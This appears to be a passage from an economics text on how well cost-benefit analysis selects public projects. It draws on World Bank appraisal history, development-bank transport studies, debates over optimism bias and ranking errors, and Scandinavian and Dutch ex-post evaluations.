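The government puts the cost at about £1 billion over the current spending review period and rejects outside estimates of £9 billion to £14 billion a year, according to correspondence that the Health and Social Care Committee (2026) published in July. Its figure covers only the first few years, and most of the £44.7 billion falls later. According to the same correspondence, the change has led to nine additional approvals. In September NICE approved Enhertu for a type of breast cancer after a two-year delay.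 pharmaphorum's *MPs seek probe into UK-US pharma deal's impact on NHS* reported that the government had refused to publish its impact assessment, citing international relations and commercial interests, and that the chairs of six parliamentary committees had asked the National Audit Office to investigate. In November the companies' trade body estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit from the higher threshold (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*), but nobody can make a similar count of the patients who will miss other care.

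The deal may still be worthwhile for its effects on trade and investment. AstraZeneca paused a £200 million expansion in Cambridge in September 2025, but announced £300 million of British investment the following April, and its chief executive credited the new pricing. But a higher threshold is a poorly targeted subsidy, like the low discount rate for American water projects, because it benefits any company that sells a new drug to the NHS, whether or not it invests in Britain.

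## Analysis written after the decision: the World Bank

NICE's committees see a drug's analysis before they decide, so a poor result can lead to rejection or a lower price. The World Bank lends to governments for projects such as roads, dams and irrigation, and its staff have often written the analysis after the Bank had decided to go ahead with a project. Few organisations have done more to develop cost-benefit analysis, and the Bank publishes enough about its finished projects for researchers to compare estimates with results.

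### How the Bank took up the method and let it lapse

The Bank adapted the shadow-pricing rules of Little and Mirrlees, who described this history in their 1990 paper after interviewing its staff. Within two or three years of their first manual, most aid agencies were using a simple version of their method, and the Bank went furthest. Two of its economists, Lyn Squire and Herman van der Tak, wrote the Bank's version, which gave extra weight to consumption by poorer people. A central projects department issued guidelines and ran workshops, and staff and consultants estimated shadow wages and conversion factors for nearly twenty countries.

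Practice was uneven even at the peak around 1981. Many country economists doubted the method or had no time for it, and some senior staff distrusted economic analysis whenever it conflicted with their hunches. During the 1980s the Bank reorganised and closed the central department. By 1990, as far as Little and Mirrlees could tell, analysts valued most non-traded goods using a single conversion factor. This had come out at 0.8 so often that an economist might be able to use that figure without calculating it. They thought this was close to the practice of the 1960s, when analysts used shadow exchange rates, and even shadow wages, "when required to make the rate of return good enough".

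Using a shadow price only when a project needs it to pass is itself a bias. If analysts apply a low shadow wage only to projects that fail at market wages, the adjustment can turn rejections into approvals but never the reverse.

Little and Mirrlees put much of the decline down to incentives. Lending grew hugely during the 1970s under the Bank's president, Robert McNamara, and staff had to find enough projects to use the money. An analyst who honestly reported unfavourably on several projects would never win promotion, which went to those whose reports helped projects through approval. Nobody they spoke to denied that these incentives had made project work worse, which Bank staff called the "McNamara effect". Analysts' average estimated return rose from 17% for projects approved in 1968 to 29% for those approved in 1980. When staff re-estimated the returns at completion, the yearly averages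 stayed between 13% and 17% in all but two of those years.

The Bank could not easily hold analysts to their forecasts, because about nine years passed between the two estimates. Little and Mirrlees added that if the Bank judged analysts by comparing the estimates, staff would have a reason to distort the second one too.

Little and Mirrlees also heard of analysts who gave a project a high rate of return but called it "unsustainable" in the same report, meaning that it would probably fail. The analysts included some risks in the return, such as lower prices for the project's output, but left out others, such as the government no longer paying for upkeep. Little and Mirrlees accepted this practice as long as the appraiser stated which risks the figure covered. Even then, the figure is a poor basis for choosing between projects. Suppose a project costs 100 and brings benefits worth 160 if the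 government maintains it and 60 if it doesn't, with even odds. The expected benefit-cost ratio is 1.1, but an analyst who assumes maintenance will report 1.6 and rank the project above a safe one with a ratio of 1.3.

### What the Bank's evaluators found in 2010

The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, which reports to the Bank's board rather than its managers, reviewed four decades of projects and interviewed current staff. Its report, *Cost-Benefit Analysis in World Bank Projects* (2010), shows that the share of projects with an estimated rate of return at approval fell from 70% to 25% between 1970 and 2008. A little over half of the fall came from a shift in lending towards sectors that seldom use cost-benefit analysis. The rest came from declining use within sectors, although Bank policy still required the analysis for every project whose benefits analysts could value in money.

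For other projects, the policy called for comparing the costs of different ways of reaching the same goal. Of the investment projects that closed in 2008 without any cost-benefit information, 24 invoked this standard. None made the comparison, though one claimed to have.

When staff did estimate a return, the evaluators found four habits that made the analysis less useful for choosing projects and its errors harder to spot.

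Staff told the evaluators that they did the analysis after the decision to proceed, and so were under considerable pressure to support it. Analysis that nearly always supports the decision provides little information. Suppose half of a country's proposals are worth building. Analysts working before the decision might pass 90% of the good proposals and 30% of the bad ones, so 75% of those that pass are good. Analysts working afterwards might pass all the good ones and 95% of the bad ones, so only 51% of those that pass are good, compared with 50% if there were no analysis. Both groups write reports showing an acceptable return, so a reader cannot tell from the figure whether the analysis came before or after the decision. Little and Mirrlees had already written that late appraisal very rarely stops a project, whereas early appraisal can still improve its design.

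Analysts also assumed that everything would go according to plan. This treats the best case as the expected one, as in the earlier example of a road with ten stages. Staff can later excuse the error by blaming each disruption on bad luck, even though the estimate left no room for any.

The alternatives that staff examined tended to be minor, such as a different way of funding the same project. This reduces the choice between projects to a decision about whether one project is good enough to fund. Nobody later evaluates the projects that the Bank never considered, so there is also no evidence about the omitted alternatives.

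Finally, staff were less likely to recalculate the return at completion when a project had a low rating. The table shows how this can affect the record of ten invented projects, all with an estimated return of 20% at approval. Five achieve 20% and five only 4%. Staff recalculate the return for all the successes but not for all the failures.

| Failures recalculated | Average return reported at completion | Apparent shortfall |
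|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 12.0% | 8.0 points |
| 4 of 5 | 12.9% | 7.1 points |
| 2 of 5 | 15.4% | 4.6 points |
| None | 20.0% | None |

If staff recalculated returns for fewer failed projects each year, reported returns would rise even if the projects were no better. The median return the Bank reported doubled, from 12% in the late 1980s to 24% in 2008, while the share of projects with a reported return shrank. The evaluators suspected that economic reforms explained some of the rise. In 43 of the 47 countries where they could test this, projects had higher returns after reforms than before. They found no confirmation that analysts had become more optimistic, but thought the evidence too thin to rule it out. The analysis also got worse over part of this period. The evaluators judged 54% of the economic analyses from 2007 and 2008 acceptable or good, compared with 70% in a similar exercise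 in the 1990s.

A review some 20 years earlier had found many of the same faults. The evaluators thought its recommendations had not dealt with the causes: a process in which decisions came before the evidence was ready, and too few checks on staff who argued for their own projects.

### A thousand projects, before and after

Before-and-after comparisons show how far off the estimates were. *Project Evaluation and Uncertainty in Practice* (Pohl and Mihaljek, 1992) covers 1,015 World Bank projects in farming, transport, energy, industry and urban development. It compares the economic rate of return estimated at approval with the rate staff estimated when construction ended, usually five to ten years later.

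The average return on the 1,015 World Bank projects was 22% at approval and 16% at completion. The return on an Indian seed project fell from 158% to 11%. A quarter of the projects ended below 10%, and 8% had a return of zero or less. With few exceptions, the Bank financed only projects with an estimated return of at least 10%, and just 46 had started below that. At least 200 projects therefore met the 10% threshold at approval but were below it at completion.

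Pohl and Mihaljek then fitted a line through the data:

Return at completion = 5.88 + 0.44 × return at approval

The expected return at completion was about 10% for a project with an estimated return of 10% at approval, about 15% for one with 20%, and about 19% for one with 30%. The return estimated at approval explained only 19% of the variation in the return at completion.

Economists call forecasts rational if outcomes match them on average at every level, so that no one could improve them just by adjusting the figures. The line relating outcomes to forecasts would then have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The Bank's line was far from this, and an official who knew its equation could have used it to make the forecasts more accurate on average.

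The usual explanations accounted for little of the rest. Projects took six years to build on average instead of the planned four, but those with longer delays did not have reliably worse returns. In theory, a two-year delay in benefits could produce the whole average gap. If a project costs 100 and brings in 22 a year indefinitely, its return is 22%, but this falls to about 16% if the benefits start two years late. One likely reason longer delays did not reliably lower returns is that spending on a late project also runs late, and if costs and benefits slip by the same amount, the rate of return does not change.

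Cost overruns had no reliable effect on returns either, though unexpected inflation was associated with lower returns. Costs were 22% above the estimate in current dollars, but prices had risen 20% more than the Bank expected, and real costs averaged 6% below the estimate. This is surprising given the 27% real overrun on the 58 dams that Awojobi and Jenkins studied. However, Pohl and Mihaljek calculated real costs from price indices rather than project files, and dropping part of a project also lowers its cost.

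Adding delays, inflation and real costs raised the share of variation explained from 19% to 20%. Commodity prices raised it to 21%. Measures of each country's economy and policies raised it to at most 24%, in a smaller sample. With the sector and region included, it reached 31%, which left more than two-thirds of the variation unexplained even with hindsight.

The factors that did help predict a project's return at completion were mostly known at the outset. Among projects with the same estimated return, those in transport had returns at completion 7.6 percentage points higher than those in agriculture, and those in East Africa had returns 12.5 points lower than those in South Asia. In this version of the equation, each extra point in the estimate at approval was associated with only 0.43 of a point more at completion. A road with an estimated return of 15% could therefore be expected to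 outperform a farm scheme in the same country with an estimated return of 30%, but staff choosing between them by the estimates would have picked the farm scheme.

### Two readings of the same numbers

The fitted line has the same form as the shrinkage formula that corrects for the optimizer's curse, with a weight of 0.44 and a class average of 10.5%. Honest analysts could therefore have produced this line if the true returns of all the proposals they assessed averaged 10.5%. The Bank's 10% hurdle would then have had to reject nearly half of those proposals. That conflicts with the testimony that appraisal rarely stopped anything, although governments may have dropped weak proposals before the Bank saw them.

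The timing of the gap is harder to reconcile with honest selection. For projects approved in the 1960s, Pohl and Mihaljek found little difference between average returns estimated at approval and at completion. The gap opened in the 1970s, when estimates at approval rose and recession and low commodity prices probably lowered the results. They thought the estimates rose because of factors inside the Bank, including a shift from infrastructure to agriculture and industry. But Little and Mirrlees observed that estimates rose in every sector, so a shift between sectors cannot be the whole explanation.

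Little and Mirrlees, who saw an earlier version of the analysis, still thought it was quite good news for cost-benefit analysis. Both estimates contain errors, so a loose fit between them does not mean the first was worthless. On their reading, the slope of 0.44 implies real differences between projects were nearly as large as the errors in estimating them. They calculated that appraisal is then worth roughly a tenth of the typical error it removes. If it removes errors of around $20 million, it is worth about $2 million per decision, far more than an analyst costs.

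They also argued that optimism does little harm when a project that would return 20% is estimated to return 40%, because it would have cleared the hurdle rate anyway. But if staff have a fixed sum to lend in a country, that project can displace one that would have returned 30%.

The two pairs of economists also disagreed about shadow prices. Pohl and Mihaljek reported that, for industrial projects, ordinary financial returns predicted the economic results just as well as estimates that used shadow prices did, and concluded that such refinements made little practical difference. Little and Mirrlees replied that the data covered only projects the Bank had accepted, so the sample would omit any tariff-protected factory rejected because of shadow prices.

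Neither side could treat the later returns as final results. The staff responsible for a project usually made the second estimate, when the project had barely begun to operate. The Bank's evaluators sometimes rated a project unsatisfactory despite a high return at completion, because they did not believe the figure. They lacked the resources to produce their own, so the original figure stayed in the database.

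### A newer sample with almost no gap

Ansar, in *Microlevel evidence from transportation projects in China*, chose to study road projects financed by the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank because their documents are public and consistent across projects. *Optimism Bias in Multilateral Development Banks’ Infrastructure Appraisals* (Parra López, 2026) is a much larger study based on the same kind of record. It uses completion reports published between 2000 and 2024 for 574 transport projects of those two banks and the Inter-American Development Bank. In the table, a project counts as having lost value if its return at completion is below the discount rate or its net present value is negative.

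| Projects | Return at approval | Return at completion | Lost value |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank, roads | 35.6% | 37.6% | 1.7% |
| World Bank, other transport | 29.9% | 29.0% | 8.2% |
| Asian Development Bank, roads | 20.0% | 21.2% | 1.1% |
| Asian Development Bank, other transport | 21.4% | 20.6% | 15.8% |
| Inter-American Development Bank, roads | 25.5% | 23.8% | 5.6% |

None of the differences between the two average returns is statistically reliable. Transport projects elsewhere have a much worse record. Parra López calculated that if the banks' non-road projects had suffered the average errors that Flyvbjerg and Bester report for railways, 41% of the World Bank's and 60% of the Asian Development Bank's would have lost value.

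Costs exceeded the forecasts behind these returns by about 11%, and delays averaged close to two years. But traffic on the roads was 5% higher than forecast, which made up for some of the extra cost. Together, the cost overrun and the extra traffic would lower the example road's benefit-cost ratio only from 1.38 to 1.31.

Averages are also a poor guide to the typical project outside the road sector. About 64% of the World Bank's railway, port, waterway and airport projects had lower returns at completion than at approval, but a minority of large successes kept the average return close to the forecast. For non-road schemes across the banks, traffic fell short of the forecast more than twice as often as it exceeded it, yet average traffic was slightly above the forecast.

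Parra López then looked for signs that analysts had inflated the estimated returns of weak projects so that they would pass. If they had, he reasoned, the projects that only just cleared the discount rate should have fallen furthest short of their forecasts. Instead, World Bank road projects with estimated returns within two percentage points of the discount rate ended with returns 60% higher than forecast on average, and the shortfalls were among the projects whose estimates exceeded the rate by the most.

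This test would miss a fair amount of inflation because, when estimates contain random errors, projects with low estimates tend to do better than forecast and those with high estimates worse. Suppose true returns average 20%, and a project's true return is, on average, half as far from 20% as its estimate. A project with an honest estimate of 11% would then return 15.5% on average. If its analyst inflates the estimate to 13% to clear a 12% hurdle, the project will still tend to beat its forecast, and the test will not detect the inflation. The Asian Development Bank approved many roads with very small margins, which could be due to inflation or to the bank having less profitable projects.

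The same pattern shows that forecasts can be right on average without being rational. Parra López fitted lines with no intercept and found slopes close to 1, so the forecasts had little average bias. This does not show that high and low forecasts were equally reliable, and his results by margin suggest that officials should have marked down the highest ones. His lines explain around 70% of the variation, but this cannot be compared with Pohl and Mihaljek's 19%, because variation around a line with no intercept is measured from zero rather than from the average.

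### How far to trust the later returns

Staff made the completion estimates in the new study about a year after the work finished. For a road with steady benefits over 30 years and a discount rate of 12%, the first year accounts for 11% of the total value. The other 89% is still a forecast, which the banks' own staff usually make with the same kind of model as the original estimate. Comparing the two estimates can reveal a cost overrun or low early traffic, but it will not reveal a wrong comparison case, because both estimates are likely to contain it.

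Parra López also found almost no correlation between errors in cost and changes in the return at completion, and only a weak one for traffic, although a higher cost should lower a project's return and more traffic should raise it. Cost and traffic are the inputs that researchers can check most easily. He suggests that the cause might be unrepresentative data, mistakes in the reports, or benefits that his inputs do not capture, such as fewer accidents. Changes of scope could also explain it, since a longer road costs more and brings more benefits.

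Gaps in reporting probably make the results outside the road sector look better than they were. Only 449 of the 574 projects had a reported return at both stages, and the sample had already excluded reports with no measure of profitability. Non-road projects with reported returns were rated significantly higher by the World Bank's evaluators than its projects in general, but road projects with reported returns were not.

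Part of the improvement since Pohl and Mihaljek's 1992 study must come from the different mix of projects. Transport had one of the smallest shortfalls in their data, and the newer study leaves out agriculture, which had most of the outright failures. The development banks also seldom finance high-speed railways, which tend to have large overruns. The rest of the improvement could come from better forecasting, better economic policy in borrowing countries or more selective reporting.

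### Whether separating the roles explains it

Parra López credits the banks' institutions with limiting optimism in appraisals. The borrowing government proposes and builds the project, the bank appraises it, and a compulsory completion report later exposes the errors. Evaluators rate the result, and the ratings affect the country's later applications. He concludes that optimism elsewhere is mainly strategic misrepresentation, which is common where one ministry proposes, appraises and pays for a project.

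His data do not test this, as he acknowledges, because all three banks work this way and he has no comparable sample of projects from organisations that don't. The World Bank's history is also evidence against it. During the 1970s governments proposed projects, the Bank appraised them and staff wrote completion reports, yet the gap between the appraisal and completion estimates grew.

A lender also has its own reasons to approve projects. The McNamara effect and the 2010 interviews indicate that pressure to approve came from inside the Bank, from managers who had money to lend and from colleagues defending their projects. The Bank's analysis may also be less independent of project sponsors than it looks. A presentation on the Bank's experience, published by Development Asia (2014), listed analysis by sponsors or their consultants among the problems, along with a 20-day limit on preparation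 and managers who gave the results little weight. The Inter-American Development Bank had similar problems. Its *Evaluation of the Quality of Economic Analysis for Projects Approved 1997-2006* judged the analysis in a representative sample of 190 projects to be of low quality.

Estimates of average returns can be accurate even when the analysis is poor, if the projects are good enough. World Bank roads had an average estimated return of 36%, three times the usual 12% discount rate, so even large errors would seldom push a road's return below that rate. The low share of roads that lost value is therefore good evidence that the Bank financed worthwhile roads, but weaker evidence that the analysis picked the best ones.

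### What the Bank has found since 2010

After the 2010 evaluation, the Bank told project teams to define what would happen without the project, justify public involvement and examine the effects on public budgets and poverty. Ezemenari and Ye (2017), in *Special Study on Benchmarking the Quality of Project Economic Analysis*, looked at the trend up to 2015, too early for the guidance to have affected many finished projects. The share of projects with an estimated return had fallen from 70% in 1975 to 36%. This is higher than the earlier 25%, but the two counts may not cover the same projects, so the difference does not prove a recovery. Of the investment projects completed between 1995 and 2015, 28% had an estimated return at both approval and completion.

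Evaluators rated 82% of the projects with both returns satisfactory, compared with 68% of the others. Ezemenari and Ye take this as support for the idea that attention to economics improves projects, and it may. But staff recalculate returns less often for projects with poor ratings, so some projects lack a recalculated return because they did poorly. Projects with both returns were also larger and, on average, in faster-growing countries.

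The latest study by Bank researchers, *Learning at Scale* (Lall, Su and Vagliasindi, 2026), is more favourable. It covers 2,500 infrastructure projects over six decades, with a mean return at completion of 24% and a median of 18.5%. Returns had risen since the late 1980s, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the Bank has become better at selecting, designing and delivering projects. Returns were higher in countries with weak institutions, and in those countries good work by the Bank was associated with returns about 12 percentage points higher.

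That result is hard to reconcile with Pohl and Mihaljek's finding that projects did worse where governments distorted prices most. Capital may be scarcer in countries with weak institutions, which would make a good road worth more there, or staff there may be more willing to leave out failures. Outsiders cannot easily check because, according to the study's data notes, Lall and colleagues coded the returns by hand from project documents that included confidential archives.

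Good management also only partly explains project outcomes. Limodio, in *The success of infrastructure projects in low-income countries*, found that poor implementation could ruin a sound World Bank project but good implementation could not make a structurally weak one succeed, so the choice of project matters even for the best teams.

All of these returns describe the project named in the loan agreement, which may not be what the loan in effect pays for. Suppose a government has 100 and would spend it on a dam with benefits of 150 even without a loan. If the Bank lends 100 for the dam, the government can spend its own money on a stadium with benefits of 70. The Bank's analysis of the dam is accurate, but what the loan has added is the stadium, which loses 30.

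Little and Mirrlees suspected that something like this could matter in India. World Bank projects there had an average return of about 23% at completion. One of them had calculated in other work that Indian public investment as a whole returned no more than 6% over roughly the same period, though that figure used market prices, so the two are not strictly comparable. The Bank might have overestimated its returns, chosen the best of the country's proposals or made its projects better than the rest, and each explanation has a different implication for how much its lending achieved. Little and Mirrlees wrote that researchers would need to find out what happened to the proposals the Bank turned down to tell these explanations apart.

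## How often biased inputs change which projects are chosen

Nobody learns how rejected proposals would have performed, so researchers disagree about how often a better project loses to a worse one. Some think biased estimates lead officials to choose the worst projects on the list. Others think good projects are so much better than bad ones that even large errors seldom reverse the ranking.

### Two views of a flawed ranking

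In *Survival of the Unfittest*, Flyvbjerg argues that promoters who understate costs and overstate benefits raise their projects' benefit-cost ratios, and that the projects with the highest ratios get the money. The chosen projects therefore tend to be those with the largest cost overruns and benefit shortfalls, a process he calls "inverted Darwinism". Proposals with more honest figures lose, although some of them would have been better. When he and the consultancy Cowi interviewed people who had worked on large British transport projects, a local planner said that planners often know a budget is too low but find it hard to tell politicians, because high costs reduce the chance of national funding.

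Flyvbjerg's argument holds "other things being equal". If two projects report the same benefit-cost ratio of 2.0, but one promoter has inflated it by 0.2 and the other by 0.8, the true ratios are 1.8 and 1.2, and the more inflated project is worse. But a project can also report a high ratio because it is good. Flyvbjerg accepts that overruns do not make cost-benefit analysis useless as such.

His examples do not settle the question either. A later evaluation of the Channel Tunnel concluded that the British economy would have been better off without it, and its return to investors was minus 14.5%. This shows that the tunnel was a bad investment, but not which project would have been funded instead. The same problem weakens Flyvbjerg and Bester's claim that biased analysis misallocates resources, because they compare finished projects with the forecasts made for them and have no data on rejected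 projects.

Eliasson and Fosgerau reply that a ranking still has some value when errors are large. They proved that projects chosen on noisy forecasts have a higher average payoff than projects drawn at random, however large the noise, as long as a better project would always get a higher forecast given the same noise.

### Disappointing projects can still be the right ones

If true ratios and errors both follow normal distributions, and the errors are unrelated to a project's merit, the size of the gain follows from a short formula:

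Gain from a noisy ranking = gain from a perfect ranking × s ÷ √(s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the true benefit-cost ratios and e is the standard deviation of the errors. The gain is the average true ratio of the funded projects minus the average true ratio of all candidates. Suppose the true ratios average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an agency funds the 20% of projects with the highest estimates.

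| Standard deviation of errors | Average forecast ratio of funded projects | Average true ratio | Share of possible gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 1.78 | 1.63 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 1.99 | 1.49 | 71% |
| 1.0 | 2.57 | 1.31 | 45% |

In the last row, the funded projects deliver about half of what the agency expected, a shortfall like those Flyvbjerg reports for railways. They are still 31% better than a random draw, so a ranking can be quite useful even when the agency has a record of large shortfalls.

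How often biased inputs change which projects are chosen depends on how widely the projects' true ratios vary. Among Swedish candidates they vary a great deal, even though professionals had already shortlisted the projects. Eliasson and Fosgerau simulated an agency picking 100 of 461 Swedish schemes using estimates with added errors. As the errors grew, the agency still picked a high share of the true best 100, while a random draw would have picked about 22 of them.

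### Simulations with national plans

Asplund and Eliasson (2016), in *Does uncertainty make cost-benefit analyses pointless?*, ran a broader test with data from the national infrastructure plans of Sweden and Norway. They simulated errors in construction costs, future demand, the effects of projects and the monetary values of benefits, then examined how the errors changed which projects were chosen and the total benefits those projects would bring. Both changed surprisingly little, even when the errors were large. Asplund and Eliasson concluded that cost-benefit analysis can "fairly consistently separate the wheat from the chaff".

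Errors in cost and demand did the most harm, so the method is most sensitive to the figures that promoters usually supply.

A small percentage loss on a national plan is still a lot of money. Asplund and Eliasson estimated that moderate reductions in uncertainty could add tens or hundreds of millions of euros to a plan's benefits. The working-paper version, Thureson and Eliasson (2016), gave a figure of nearly €100 million per plan for a 10% cut in general uncertainty. Both estimates assume that the government follows the analysis. Under the formula above, when errors are as large as the real differences between projects, cutting them by 10% raises the gain from ranking by about 5%.

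Simulations based on official estimates, which already contain errors, probably make rankings look more reliable than they are. Suppose official benefit-cost ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5, which combines real differences with a standard deviation of 0.3 and independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.4. Ranking projects by the official ratios then achieves 60% of the gain from ranking them by their true ratios. A researcher who treats the official ratios as true and adds new errors with a standard deviation of 0.4 will calculate 78%.

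Börjesson, Eliasson and Lundberg (2014), in *Is CBA Ranking of Transport Investments Robust?*, tested disputed assumptions rather than random errors. They changed the relative values of different benefits and the assumptions about car ownership, types of car and driving costs, then counted how many of the 150 highest-ranked projects changed. The full list had 479 projects, according to Mouter, Holleman and colleagues (2015) in *Towards improved handling of uncertainty in cost-benefit analysis*.

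| Changed assumption | Changes in the top 150 |
|---|---|
| Safety benefits doubled | 22 |
| Freight benefits doubled | 14 |
| Personal travel benefits doubled | 11 |
| Emission benefits doubled | 5 |
| Value of time varies by type of travel | 5 |
| Package of climate policies | 3 |
| Oil price doubled | 2 |
| Break in the trend of car ownership | 2 |
| No plug-in hybrids | 1 |

If the value of safety is doubled, 128 of the 150 selected projects are still selected. The projects that change are mostly near the cut-off, where benefit-cost ratios are similar, so choosing the wrong ones loses little benefit. Suppose the 150 projects cost 100 each and bring total benefits of 37,500. If 22 of them bring benefits of 140 each and the projects they displaced would have brought 150 each, the loss is 220, or 0.6% of the total.

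Revaluing a benefit can change the ranking only of projects with different mixes of benefits. Transport schemes mostly offer time savings, safety and cheaper driving, so their rankings should be fairly stable. The result is much weaker evidence about a choice between a road and a rule on air pollution, where leaving out the price of one effect can determine which is chosen.

The tests also did not cover the discount rate. *Annex 4 Sweden*, a document on Swedish appraisal published by the British government, records that Sweden cut its rate from 4% to 3.5% because the head of the transport agency intervened, without new scientific evidence. That cut is enough to rank the example dam, with its 100 years of benefits, above the example road.

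### When errors depend on merit

The optimistic results all assume that errors are unrelated to a project's merit. In Eliasson and Fosgerau's model, the noise is independent of the true payoff, and their simulation draws the errors for every road and railway from the same distributions. The assumption would fail if promoters inflated weak projects more than strong ones.

For example, an agency has 200 to spend and is choosing among five projects that each cost 100. In both right-hand columns, promoters or analysts add the same five errors (0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2), so the average inflation is the same, but the errors fall on different projects in each column.

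| Project | True ratio | Errors unrelated to merit | Weakest projects inflated most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| B | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| C | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| D | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| E | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Funded | A and B | A and D | E and D |
| Benefits | 340 | 300 | 220 |

Choosing two projects at random would bring 280 on average. With unrelated errors, the ranking brings 300 of a possible 340, which is still better than a random choice. When the weakest projects have the most inflated figures, the ranking does worse than a random choice, as Flyvbjerg predicts.

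The ranking reverses completely only if promoters inflate a project's ratio by more than 0.2 for each 0.2 that its true ratio falls, which is fairly extreme behaviour. In this example they add 0.3. If they added only 0.1, the reported ratios would run from 1.8 down to 1.4 and the order would stay correct. But the gaps between projects would be half as wide, so random errors would do more damage. With random errors as large as the real differences, the ranking would achieve 45% of the possible gain instead of 71%.

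Whether biased inputs change the ranking of projects also depends on the decision rule. Under a known hurdle, as in the earlier model of a promoter, exaggeration makes weak projects look as good as stronger ones, but not better. Weak projects are more likely to rank above stronger ones when projects compete for a fixed budget. Even then, this happens only if promoters of weak projects are more willing to exaggerate than promoters of strong ones, and nobody has measured whether they are.

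The clearest evidence that errors are not simply random is that they differ between types of project. For example, overstatement is much larger for railways than for roads. Within a single type, there is too little evidence to tell whether errors are simply random.

### What an appraisal is worth

A simple model nearly reproduces Little and Mirrlees's rule of thumb that an appraisal is worth about a tenth of the typical error it removes.

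Suppose the net present values of an agency's proposals average zero, with a standard deviation of $20 million. Without analysis, the agency gains nothing on average, whether it approves every proposal or none. With perfect analysis, it approves only the good half and gains $8.0 million per proposal. If the analysis has errors that also have a standard deviation of $20 million, the agency gains $5.6 million per proposal, which is most of the available value in this model. Removing the errors would add $2.3 million per proposal, or 12% of the errors' standard deviation.

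Appraisal adds much less when nearly all the proposals are good. If they are worth $20 million on average, with the same spread and errors, approving them all gains $20 million per proposal, and careful use of the flawed analysis raises that to only $20.5 million. This may apply to the development banks' roads, most of which had estimated returns far above the discount rate. The rule also assumes that errors are unrelated to merit. An agency would do better with no analysis than by relying on the reversed ranking in the table.

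### Full analyses repeated after construction

Repeating the whole analysis once a project is in use is a more direct check than simulating the possible effects of errors, but few governments do it.

Odeck and Kjerkreit (2019), in *The accuracy of benefit-cost analyses (BCAs) in transportation*, compared the original analyses of 27 Norwegian roads with results after the roads had been open for at least five years. The original analyses had underestimated net present value by 50% on average. Planners had often underestimated both traffic and its growth. Construction costs were 5% higher than forecast, but the extra benefits outweighed this.

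The 50% error in net present value can come from much smaller forecasting errors, because net present value is the difference between two larger numbers. Suppose planners expect a road to cost 100 and bring benefits of 120, but it costs 105 and brings 135. Its net present value rises by half, from 20 to 30, although the forecast of benefits was only 11% too low. For ranking, the value per dollar invested matters more, and Odeck and Kjerkreit found that the analyses underestimated this by only 0.14 percentage points on average. They judged that the analyses had performed fairly well. But rankings are disturbed by errors that differ between projects, and errors in opposite directions cancel in that average. When Odeck and Kjerkreit ignored the direction of the errors, the average error was larger.

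These roads did better than forecast, whereas the optimizer's curse should make chosen projects do worse. One possible reason is that Norwegian officials pay little attention to the ratio when choosing roads, which would weaken both the curse and the incentive to inflate benefits.

In a contrasting Dutch case, Bos and de Swart (2024), in *Towards a better comparison of ex-post and ex-ante BCA's*, re-analysed a waterway project more than ten years after the government had carried it out. They also worked out what would have happened without the project, which many repeated analyses leave vague. They found a net loss, whereas the original analysis had shown a net gain.

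Part of such a difference can come from changes in the official method, so Bos and de Swart changed the original assumptions one at a time to separate forecasting errors from new guidelines. The example road has a forecast net present value of 38.3. If traffic and benefits turn out a quarter lower, that falls to 3.8. If the finance ministry has meanwhile raised the discount rate from 4% to 5%, it falls again to −7.8. The forecasting error accounts for 34.6 of the decline and the new rate for 11.5. Without this separation, a reader might blame the forecasters for a loss that appears only at the new rate. The split depends on the order of the steps. If the analyst changes the rate first, the forecasting error accounts for 30.7.

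A single waterway cannot show how often results turn negative. Wang's 2023 University of Sydney thesis, *A Benefit-Cost Analysis of Benefit-Cost Analysis*, drew on more than 100 completed transport projects in Asian developing countries, the United States and Australia. Wang found weaknesses in the inputs and in the technique itself, but did not dispute the underlying theory. Another weakness was that the results played only a limited part in decisions.

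### Decisions that ignore the analysis

Governments can misallocate money by ignoring excellent analysis. In the five-project example, an agency that had perfect estimates but ignored them would get 280 on average instead of 340. That loss of 60 is larger than the loss of 40 from following a ranking with unrelated errors.

In Norway, a road project's benefit-cost ratio has almost no correlation with its chance of entering the national transport plan. *Why don't cost-benefit results count for more?* (Sager, 2016) examines the reasons. Sager found that politicians make few changes to the list they receive from the road experts, so the road authority itself seems to put little weight on its own calculations. He also found that Norway's oil revenue was not a strong reason for neglecting them.

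The effect is visible in Norway's road plans. In *Explaining low economic return on road investments*, Halse and Fridstrøm (2019) report that a large majority of planned projects have a negative net present value. They studied 267 candidate projects for the 2010–2019 national plan and 220 for the 2014–2023 plan. They scored each project by dividing its net present value by its construction cost, so a project breaks even at zero. Coastal roads scored 0.22 to 0.40 lower than similar inland roads, and roads in municipalities close to large towns scored higher. Much of the variation remained unexplained.

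Halse and Fridstrøm compared the transport agencies' actual recommendations for the later plan with a list of every project that at least broke even. The agencies proposed to spend the most in the areas where the least central fifth of the population lives. Funding the break-even list would have meant spending the most in the areas where the next fifth lives, and little in the remotest or most central areas.

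By the method's own standard, this is misallocation. But a government may want to keep remote places connected, and cost-benefit analysis gives that aim no weight unless somebody adds one. The analysis can still show what the aim costs. A ministry that spends 100 on a remote road with benefits of 60, when the same money spent on another road would have brought benefits of 130, gives up 70 to help the remote area. Halse and Fridstrøm note that governments seldom make this trade-off explicit.

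The ratio has more influence in Sweden, but Andersson and colleagues found that this is true only of the transport agency's proposal, not of the programme that politicians adopt. Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues (2014) compared the two countries and found that both governments tend to favour regions where they have strong electoral support. The researchers also thought that the prospect of a test for cost efficiency seems to remove many poor projects early in planning. A study of only the final list would miss this effect.

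Mackie, Worsley and Eliasson (2014), in *Transport appraisal revisited*, think analysis is most likely to come too late to affect the decision when planning starts from a perceived problem, such as a congested junction. If people think the problem is serious enough, even a poor solution looks better than doing nothing.

The way analysts present results can also lead officials to trust those results too much or too little. Mouter and colleagues cite a review of 106 Dutch transport analyses, only a quarter of which gave decision-makers a clear range instead of a single figure. In a survey of 86 people involved in Dutch appraisals, some described politicians who treated a benefit-cost ratio above 1 as decisive because they did not know how uncertain it was. Others described sceptics who dismissed the whole analysis because its figures were falsely precise.

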